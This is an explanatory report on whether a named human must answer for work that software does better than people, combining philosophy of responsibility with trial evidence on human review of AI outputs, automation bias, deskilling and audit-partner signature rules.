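# Human accountability for work that machines do better than people

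## What does it mean to be accountable for work that a machine does better?

An *accountable person* here means a named human who must answer for a piece of work and bears some consequence if it is wrong. People have long answered for work that others did: employers for employees, captains for crews, senior doctors for junior ones. These arrangements often rest on the assumption that whoever answers for the work could have spotted a mistake in it. That assumption is harder to maintain when a machine does the task better than people do. It is unclear whether such work still needs an accountable person, and whether someone can be accountable for output she has never looked at.

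Suppose a clinic uses software to read chest scans for signs of cancer and, by the clinic's own records, the software makes fewer errors than the doctors. A doctor still signs every report. Sometimes she has studied the scan, sometimes she has glanced at it, and on a busy day she may not have opened it. Then a patient whose scan the software called clear turns out to have a tumour that was visible on the scan. The patient's family says the doctor is responsible, which could mean several things.

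### The senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the different senses of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain, which the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning he was sane. Hart also lists a sense in which "responsible" means liable to be punished or to have to pay.

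The doctor has a duty in advance, because the clinic gave her the job of signing. She also played a causal part, though a smaller one than the captain's, since the report would not have gone out without her signature. Neither fact settles whether she deserves blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter on whether artificial intelligence leaves harms for which nobody is responsible, separates these senses of responsibility with the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. In one version, a fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. In another, she drops it on purpose. She causes the deaths in both versions but is morally responsible for them only in the second. However, her post also gave her duties, such as checking the tubes for cracks, and if she neglected those, she may deserve blame even for an accident. Much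 of the argument about the doctor is over whether the software's error was an accident like the fly or something she had a duty to check for, like a crack.

Philosophers divide moral responsibility further. Gary Watson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out, distinguished attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it comes from her own values and so reveals something about her. Holding her accountable also involves demanding certain conduct and treating her worse if she falls short, which raises questions of fairness that attribution alone does not. David Shoemaker added a third kind, answerability, and argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that a complete theory needs all three. In his later work, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility from the Margins* summarises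 it, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgment and accountability her regard for others. Someone can be responsible in one of these ways but not in another.

Angela Smith (2012) disagrees in a reply with the same main title, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. She holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Her test is whether it makes sense to demand that a person justify something. It makes no sense, for example, to ask someone to justify their height. She considers what Shoemaker calls accountability to be just answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others.

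Her test is useful even to readers who reject her conclusion. When asked why she reported the scan as clear, the doctor can point to what she saw if she read it. Otherwise, she can honestly say only that the software classified it as clear and that she had good reason to trust the software. That answer makes sense, but it justifies her reliance on the software without telling the family anything about the scan.

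Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that the basic sort of responsibility is the ability to give an account of oneself as a rational being, by offering a justification or an excuse, even a bad one. A man who explains that the wind blew him sideways has not given that sort of account, because the wind was not his reason for doing anything. Gardner thinks Hart overemphasized liability to suffer consequences, which at a deeper level gets its moral importance from the ability to answer for oneself. If he is right, somebody would still need to be able to answer for the clinic's work even if an insurance fund met every claim against it.

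Four of these terms recur, and people often confuse them. *Answerability* means that others may demand reasons, acknowledgement or an apology from a person for a harm. *Fault* is doing wrong, or failing to do what one ought, without justification or excuse. *Blameworthiness* is deserving blame, which on most accounts requires fault. *Liability* is being subject to a sanction or a duty to compensate, and it can exist without fault. So the doctor may owe the family an explanation even though she deserves no blame, and the clinic may owe them money even though nobody there did anything wrong.

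### Control and knowledge

Before blaming anyone, philosophers usually ask for two things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats as separately necessary and jointly sufficient. The *control condition* requires that the person could influence what happened. The *epistemic condition* requires that she knew, or should have known, what might happen. (A minority fold knowledge into control.)

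In the entry's example, John presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless. He seems less blameless if he ignored a sign that read "Caution: activates treadmill", or threw away the booklet that explained the equipment. Most philosophers accept that ignorance does not fully excuse someone who is at fault for being ignorant. They disagree about what John must have foreseen to be blameworthy. On a strict view, he must have believed that Mary might break her arm, while on a looser one it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt.

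When the doctor signs a report without reading it, she has no particular reason to think that report is false, but she knows that some of the reports she signs this year will be. She may well fail the epistemic condition on the strict view, though she seems to meet it on the looser one. Her control is also limited. She is allowed to reopen any scan and refuse to sign, but if she has two hundred reports to get through before lunch, she has little practical ability to refuse. As the software improves, she has less reason to suspect any single report. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible and nobody meets the conditions.

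### Answering to someone

Scholars of public administration more often treat accountability as a relation than as a property of one person, such as the doctor. Bovens's 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a superior, a professional association or a journalist. The actor must explain and defend their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and reach a verdict that may have consequences for the actor.

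Bovens includes consequences in his definition of accountability, though some scholars think that reporting and debate suffice. He argues that without at least the possibility of consequences, an actor who supplies information is only being forthcoming. He avoids the narrower word "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen often have no formal power to punish but can still get people redress, and partly because forums sometimes reward actors. A ruined reputation counts as a consequence. Publishing the software's error rates on its website makes the clinic transparent but not accountable, because it has not yet given an account to anyone who can question it.

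The software might print an explanation of its reading, and a patient might question it further, but it has nothing to lose, which counts against treating it as the actor. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes the same point about blame. It argues that holding something responsible is useless if other people's reactions cannot affect it, and that they cannot affect present machines. The paper leaves open whether this will always be so.

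The actor in Bovens's definition can be an organisation, so the definition alone does not require a named human. It also does not specify whether the "conduct" an actor accounts for is reading the scan or deciding to rely on software that reads scans.

### What "better" means

In this report, *machine superiority* means that a machine's output on a defined task is better on average than that of the people who would otherwise do it. An average leaves out a lot of detail. Suppose, for example, that in every 1,000 scans the doctors get 50 wrong and the software gets 30 wrong.

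The software can still do more harm. Suppose 5 of its 30 errors are missed cancers and the rest are false alarms, while only 2 of the doctors' 50 errors are missed cancers. If a missed cancer is as bad as *w* false alarms, the software's errors add up to 25 + 5*w* and the doctors' to 48 + 2*w*. The software does more harm if *w* is greater than 7⅔. Most people would consider a missed cancer much worse than eight false alarms.

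Software can also do better than doctors overall but worse for some patients. Suppose 900 of the patients belong to one group and 100 to another, and the doctors get 5% wrong in each, or 50 in all. The software gets only 30 wrong, but 12 of those are in the small group, where the error rate rises from 5% to 12%. Something similar has happened in American hospitals. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a widely used algorithm that underrated how ill Black patients were. A corrected version would have raised the percentage of Black patients marked for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5.

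A better average also doesn't guarantee that the machine is right in a particular case. Suppose the software misreads 30 scans and the doctors misread 50, with 10 scans misread by both. Then the software alone is wrong on 20 and the doctors alone are wrong on 40. If each reading is a yes or no, they disagree on 60 scans, and the software is right on 40 of those. A doctor who knows only that the software disagrees with her should therefore accept its reading, though she will be wrong one time in three. Overruling it at every disagreement would raise the number of errors from 30 to 50, while never overruling it would let through 20 errors that she would have avoided by herself. Whether she should ever overrule it depends on how well she can tell the 20 disagreements where it is wrong from the 40 where it is right, which experiments can measure.

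Errors also spread differently when a machine does the work. Suppose one scan in 1,000 shows a rare kind of tumour that the software always misses. If a hundred clinics use this software and each reads 10,000 scans a year, it will miss 1,000 of these tumours a year. Different doctors would miss some and catch others, so a second opinion might find a tumour that the first doctor missed, although doctors' errors are not fully independent, since a hard scan tends to be hard for everyone. A second clinic with the same software would repeat the first one's mistake. Each clinic sees only ten such cases a year, perhaps too few for its doctors to notice a pattern. However, one repair to the software helps all hundred clinics at once.

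At present, the clearest cases of machines outperforming people are tasks where a program can score the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list several in which AI agents beat expert humans, including tuning small language models and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. The agents did worse in their own experiment, which gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written the work and had their own favoured approach to the question. The main runs also used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have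 since overtaken, though a repeat of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. In medicine, Conteh and colleagues describe image-reading models as comparable in accuracy to expert radiologists, not better, and report that radiology systems became much less accurate in hospitals whose patients differed from those in the training data. The clinic example is therefore hypothetical. However, it involves a narrow, repeated task whose answer can often be checked against later facts, which makes it closer to the tasks where machines beat experts than to open-ended research.

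### Two claims

The *necessity claim* is that some accountable person is needed even when the machine does better. Whether it is true depends on the person's purpose. She might be there to catch errors, which is the purpose that machine superiority threatens most directly. She might be there so that somebody has a personal reason to prevent errors, or so that somebody pays for the harm, though a company or an insurer could pay without any named human. Or she might be there to answer to the people who were harmed. The claim could hold for one of these purposes and fail for the others, and a rule that only requires a human signature leaves unclear which purpose it serves.

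The *separability claim* is that a person can be accountable for an output without review. *Review* means that a person inspects the individual output before anyone uses it and has the power to change or reject it. The alternative, *process oversight*, is responsibility for choosing, testing, limiting, monitoring and stopping a system without inspecting each output. If the claim is right, the doctor can answer for a scan she never opened, because she tested the software on the clinic's own patients, set limits on its use and would have switched it off if errors had risen. A sceptic will reply that the family asked about the scan and she is answering for the software instead.

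The two claims are independent, but a familiar argument connects them. If someone must be accountable for every report (the necessity claim), and nobody can be accountable for a report she has not checked (the denial of the separability claim), then a doctor must check every report. Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept that conclusion, even for a clinic where the doctor's checking makes the reports worse.

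## Does human review improve work that a machine does better?

A reviewer improves a machine's work only if she repairs more of it than she damages. She repairs an output when it is wrong and she corrects it, and she damages one when it is right and she changes it anyway. Suppose the machine gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs. For each output, she removes *e* × *c* errors on average and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. The number of errors therefore falls only if

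*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If a machine gets 3% of 10,000 outputs wrong, it makes 300 errors. A reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors and spoils 2% of its correct outputs would fix 120 errors but spoil 194 of the 9,700 correct outputs, raising the number of errors to 374. If the machine got 20% wrong, the same reviewer would fix 800 of its 2,000 errors and introduce 160, reducing the number to 1,360.

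The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but with the better machine there are fewer errors for her to correct and more right outputs for her to spoil. Her corrections and mistakes cancel out when the machine's error rate is about 4.8%, and below that rate the output is better without her. To improve the output of a machine that is wrong 3% of the time, a reviewer has to be more than 32 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

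The formula also explains why the imaginary clinic's doctor, whose software misreads 3% of scans, would do harm by overruling it whenever she disagreed. Her *c* would be 67%, far better than the 40% above, but her *f* would be about 4%, which is too high when the software makes so few errors. If she never overruled it, both would be zero. A change in her willingness to overrule moves both numbers in the same direction, so it can't replace the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones.

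### Grave errors and ordinary ones

Counting errors gives a missed tumour the same weight as a misspelt name. Suppose 10 of the machine's 300 errors are grave and each does as much harm as 50 ordinary ones. If an ordinary error counts as 1 unit of harm, the machine's errors total 290 + 500 = 790 units. Suppose also that 9 of the reviewer's 120 fixes are of grave errors, so her fixes remove 111 + 450 = 561 units. If the 194 errors she introduces are all ordinary, they add 194. Her review then reduces the harm from 790 to 423 units, even though it raises the number of errors from 300 to 374.

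Finding nine of the ten grave errors is a lot to expect of her, but if she found only four, the same 40% as for errors in general, the cost would still fall to 668. The result depends more on the assumption that her own mistakes are all minor. If she found nine grave errors but introduced eight new ones, the cost would rise to 815, and the work would be better without her review.

A clinic can partly control which mistakes its reviewers make. It could let the doctor call back patients the software had cleared, but not clear patients it had flagged. Her mistakes would then all be false alarms. But she could no longer correct the software's false alarms, and calling back many healthy people also does harm.

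### Experiments on people and machines together

Few studies report *c* and *f* separately, but many report how well people did alone, how well the machine did alone and how well the two did together. That is enough to show the net effect of review, and so whether real reviewers meet the condition.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's input, which is close to review.

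On average, people with a machine did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). When the people were better than the machine, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = +0.46). When the machine was better, the combination did worse than the machine alone (*g* = −0.54) but still much better than the people alone. A hospital that gives its doctors software that outperforms them will therefore probably see their results improve, and it may not notice that the software alone would have done even better.

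Two tasks were tested with the same experimental design, and the software was right 73% of the time in each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software, which was worse than the software alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software, which was better than either alone.

Since *e* was 27% in both tasks, the different outcomes must come from *c* and *f*. With the hotel reviews, people changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right, and the error rate rose from 27% to 31%. With the birds it fell to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the software made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If they are right, review helps less when the machine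 is better than people, both because there are fewer errors to find and because the reviewers are worse at recognising them.

The averages cover experiments with very different results. About 85% of the effects came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and machines together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain was not statistically significant. The participants ranged from doctors to people doing small paid tasks online, and the researchers chose tasks that suited an experiment. Comparing each human-machine pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone also biases the result slightly against the pair, because the higher score may be partly due to luck.

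The experiments are also old by the standards of this field, and few of them used *generative AI*, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using almost entirely different studies, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 effects in 420 papers) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 effects where researchers had also tested the AI alone). The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

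AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for this update, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual numbers may be wrong. The update covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the systems in it are probably weaker than the ones people use now. In one exploratory result, the combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which differs from having a person check finished work.

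### Do reviewers need more practice?

These experiments arguably never gave people a fair chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn when to overrule the machine.

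The pair did slightly better than the better partner alone when participants got that feedback (*g* = 0.12) and slightly worse when they did not (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in studies where the machine also explained its answers, with estimates of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The +0.30 estimate is based on only 24 effects, and its range of plausible values includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so something else about the studies that offered it may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

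Their argument is reasonable, but feedback can improve people's performance without making them useful reviewers. In three studies that had case-by-case data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to side with the better-performing AI when they had informative signals, which means they spoil fewer good outputs. However, a person who learns to agree with the machine almost every time can at best equal it. To improve on it, she has to learn which of its answers are wrong. The clinic's doctor would have trouble learning that, because she may not find out for years, if ever, whether a scan she passed as clear contained a tumour.

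### Doctors with language models

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, a 2023 language model, as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

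The trial didn't quite test whether doctors make a machine's answers worse, though people often cite this result as evidence that they do. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave the model when it worked alone, while the doctors typed whatever they liked into a chat window. A third of the doctors in the GPT-4 group had used such a model once at most. Many of the doctors may never have seen an answer as good as the ones that scored 92%.

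Everett, Bunning and colleagues dealt with that problem in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), using the same cases and scoring. They built a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case independently, then set its analysis beside the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. The 70 doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they wrote their own first, and 75% with only their usual sources. The AI alone scored 87% according to the results section, or 90% according to the abstract. The difference between its score and the assisted doctors' scores was not statistically significant.

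So better design closed most of the gap that the earlier trial had found. The doctors did nearly as well as the machine, but the trial gives no sign that their input improved the machine's results. It was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Both trials also used a model that has since been replaced by much stronger ones. If the newer models make fewer errors on such cases, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

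Trials on other kinds of medical work have found much the same. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do for patients in five written cases, where there was often no single right answer, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises the trial, the physicians with GPT-4 also took longer and did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled the peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025, of which they found only ten. Again, people working with AI did not always do better than the AI alone, though Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the evidence as highly uncertain.

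Very few studies examine review in the strict sense, where a doctor inspects a finished output and decides whether to release it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) comes close. An AI system interviewed actors playing patients over text chat and held back all individual medical advice until a supervising doctor had approved it. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors did the same job under the same rule. The supervisors strongly preferred the AI's consultations. But every group had a supervisor, so the comparison does not measure how much the supervision added.

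*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the largest trial in this area, which took place in the Swedish breast-screening programme and has the same gap. Among more than 105,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while the standard arrangement of two radiologists per scan found 5.0. The AI-supported radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, and the number of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds did not rise. This is strong evidence that AI improves radiologists' work, but the trial did not test whether radiologists improve the AI's work, because no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone.

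### Why reviewers miss what they could have caught

A clinic might estimate *c* by having its doctors read scans without the software and measuring how often they are right on the scans the software gets wrong. This estimate would probably be too high, because people who see a machine's answer tend to accept it and overlook evidence against it, which is called *automation bias*.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had written. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. In the formula, *c* was therefore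 about one fifth for the inexperienced readers and a little under one half for the very experienced ones. The readings had no consequences for any patient, and a real product would not be wrong on 12 scans out of 40, so the size of the effect in practice could be quite different.

A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. A clinic that used 71% for *c* in the formula would have overestimated it by a factor of about 1.8. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, but it is relevant to the family whose scan the software marked clear, because the doctor might have seen the tumour by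 reading the scan before the software did.

Training may not protect reviewers from automation bias. In a trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received sound suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious errors planted in them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that the faulty advice lowered the physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points. Every participant had taken the course, though, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

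Deferring to a good adviser is often sensible, and people do it with human advisers too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. If the clinic's software is right on 97 scans out of 100, a doctor will usually be right to trust it, but the habit of trusting it makes her less likely to catch its mistakes on the other three. The way an employer organises the work can strengthen this habit. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. He argues that time pressure and productivity targets make the problem worse.

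### Loss of skill

A reviewer's *c* can also decline over the years because she no longer does the work herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called problems like this the "ironies of automation". People who mostly watch a machine get little practice, yet they are expected to step in when it fails.

The most direct medical evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Four Polish endoscopy centres had introduced software to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which the 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study had no comparison group, so different patients or the time of year could account for some of the fall, and three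 months is too short to show whether it lasts.

Even a modest decline in the share of errors a reviewer corrects can change whether review is worthwhile. Suppose a machine gets 5% of 10,000 outputs wrong, and a reviewer introduces errors into 2% of the correct ones, adding 190 errors. If she corrects 40% of the machine's 500 errors, review lowers the total from 500 to 490. If she corrects only 30%, the total rises to 540. A clinic that measured the benefit of review in the first year could therefore be wrong about it by the third, even if the software hadn't changed.

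### Unusual cases

Defenders of review could reasonably reply to most of this evidence that experiments use ordinary cases, while a person's judgment matters most in unusual ones. Goh and colleagues excluded extremely rare conditions when they chose their six cases, and doctors had already organized each patient's information into a written summary before the model received it. The researchers warn against treating their results as support for diagnosis without a doctor. Short experiments also can't show much about rare failures. If a machine fails badly once in 1,000 cases, a participant who reviews 30 cases has about a 3% chance of seeing a failure.

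The reply assumes that people do better than the machine on unusual cases. For rare diseases, the available evidence suggests the opposite. *RareLens* (2026) reports that doctors diagnosed rare diseases much better with its model's help but still did worse than the model alone. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), which followed five junior specialists, unaided doctors did worst on the rarest diseases, and their performance on those diseases was steadier with AI assistance. This is not very surprising, since a doctor may see a rare disease once in a career, while a model may have learned from many published accounts of it.

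These studies only partly answer the objection, because a disease that is rare among patients may still be well covered in a model's training data. Machines have more trouble with cases that differ from their training data, such as scans from a new type of scanner, and with cases where they never received an important fact, such as something the patient mentioned in the corridor. People could have an advantage in these cases, and may also have one early in a consultation, when the complaint is vague and someone has to decide what to ask. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) reports on a test in which 21 language models were much better at naming a final diagnosis than at this earlier, open-ended reasoning.

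Reviewers who see one case at a time can still miss that a machine is failing widely. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been looking at those alerts all along. The program was clearly no better than people at the task, so it is a poor guide to how often good software fails, but it shows that people can routinely see a system's outputs without discovering that it is failing badly.

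How much review can help at a particular clinic depends on how far its doctors' errors overlap with the software's, because a doctor who would have made the same mistake can't correct it. Amoei and colleagues point out that some cases are hard for both. In breast screening, the lesions that radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI too. They propose that each hospital have its doctors and the model judge the same cases separately, then count how often only the doctor is wrong, only the model is wrong, or both are. In their invented example, the model alone is wrong in 6% of cases and both are wrong in 1.5%, so even a doctor who never deferred to the model could correct at most four-fifths of its errors.

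Measuring how often a model and doctors are wrong together takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if this happens more than 1.2 times as often as expected by chance, and treating the result as inconclusive if the margin of error includes that limit. At the error rates in their example, a model and doctors whose errors were independent would pass 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published these figures for a language model tested on the hospital's own cases.

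If a hospital did find a type of case where its doctors had the advantage, it would make sense for them to review that type. Suppose that 100 of the 300 errors in the earlier example's 10,000 machine outputs fall among 500 outputs that someone can identify in advance as risky. The original reviewer, who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs, would fix 40 of those 100 errors and introduce 8. The total would fall from 300 to 268, whereas it rose to 374 when she reviewed everything. The 200 errors among the other 9,500 outputs would remain, and the benefit of her review would depend on how well the 500 were chosen.

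## Does making someone bear the consequences reduce errors?

Few of the reviewers in these experiments had much to lose by letting an error through. A doctor who could lose money, her reputation or her licence might check more carefully. The incentive argument for an accountable person is that people take more care when their errors can hurt them, and that because a machine has nothing to lose, some person must.

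The last step of the argument is not yet justified. Software can make fewer errors without facing consequences, because its developers can retrain it and its buyers can test it. The developers and buyers need a reason to do so, but that doesn't show that the person who signs needs one too. It also matters how people behave when they bear the consequences of errors.

Incentives might reduce automation bias if it comes from carelessness. The guidance document *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) recommends strong accountability at the point of use as a remedy. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Where experts did a task from their own jobs,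 the bias was much weaker or absent. But experts also know more than online workers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having a stake. And the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment showed a strong bias even though they were experts doing familiar work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. If a little extra work discourages people from correcting mistakes, a penalty for not correcting them might encourage people to correct more, though the experiment did not test that.

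### When accountability improves judgment

According to Hall (2015), a 1999 review of accountability research by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability can either weaken or strengthen people's biases. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that most forms of accountability do nothing good for judgment. For accountability to help, people must expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

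Tetlock's explanation is that people who can't guess what an audience wants to hear have to prepare for any objection. If they know before seeing the evidence that they will have to justify their conclusion, they often examine the evidence more carefully and pay more attention to whatever doesn't fit. People who know the audience's views can more easily just agree with them, and people who have already committed themselves can put their effort into defending what they did.

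In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agencies, staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable over what was most accurate. The National Academies distinguish accountability that changes how intelligence analysts think from accountability that changes only what they say they think. Hall also lists studies that link accountability to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping of older people.

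The clinic's doctor is accountable in roughly the way that doesn't help. She knows that her employer wants the queue cleared and trusts the software. If a patient's tumour turns up later, she has to defend a signature she has already given. The clinic could come closer to Tetlock's conditions, though it would cost more than adding a signature line to the form. It could tell her before she starts work that an outside specialist will question her about a few of that day's scans, without revealing what the specialist thinks of the software.

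### Accountability with a machine in the loop

More care helps only if the reviewer has a way to find the error. Skitka's *Automation* reports an experiment for NASA in which 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with an aid that flagged events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and those without it to about 84. However, the aid failed to flag six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of them, compared with 0.2 for the others. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed it about four times. They had been warned that the aid could be wrong and knew that the other instruments were always right, so they could have found its errors by glancing at those instruments.

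These are the errors that a personal stake is most likely to prevent. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the idea in 2000 by varying what people were accountable for when they worked with automation. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, cites their experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that there is little research. What people are accountable for plausibly matters, because a doctor who has to answer for her speed has a reason to accept whatever the software says.

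Another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. The result is encouraging for aids that are often wrong, because they leave a careful person many errors to correct, but it is weak evidence about software that errs on 3% of scans.

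Direct tests with current AI systems are hard to find. In León, Chiou and Wilkins's *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and half of them expected to have to justify their strategy. Accountability made people share more, but sharing resources with an agent is a different task from finding its mistakes.

Such a test would need to measure the good outputs that accountable reviewers spoil as well as the errors they catch, because worried reviewers may just overrule the machine more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how this can happen, although the experiment varied the interface and not accountability. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. People rejected 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the right advice with one interface, and 35% and 23% with another. The interface changed how readily people overruled the AI, with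 no detectable improvement in their ability to tell good advice from bad. Over the whole experiment, people were wrong in about 36% of trials, but would have been wrong in only 25% if they had accepted all the advice. If fear of consequences makes reviewers more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad, it will make a good machine's output worse.

### Naming the auditor

Accounting offers a test outside the laboratory. Regulators in several countries have required accounting firms to name the audit partner, the senior accountant who leads the check of a company's accounts and is responsible for her team's work. They did this partly because they hoped she would take more care.

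In the United Kingdom, the partner in charge of an audit has had to sign the report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) found that in the first year of the requirement, there were fewer signs that companies had managed their reported earnings, auditors expressed formal reservations about the accounts more often, and audit fees rose. Comparisons with American and other European companies generally supported the view that audits had improved.

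American accounting firms have had to name the partner in charge of each audit since January 2017. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees rose in the first year and that audits finished sooner. Something else might also have changed between the two years, so *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) added two comparison groups: companies that had already identified their audit partner at shareholder meetings, and companies whose audit reports came out shortly before the rule took effect.

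In these comparisons, eight of the nine measures of quality showed no significant effect. The exception was that companies' earnings reflected bad news sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already identified the partner, but not significantly relative to the other group.

The null result for the American rule could reflect too small a sample, but the data limit how large the missed effect could be. One common measure of audit quality is the size of accounting adjustments that a company's circumstances don't explain. In the British study, this fell by 0.041 relative to the comparison companies. For the American rule, the plausible range relative to companies that had already named their partner ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Even the largest fall in that range is less than half the British one.

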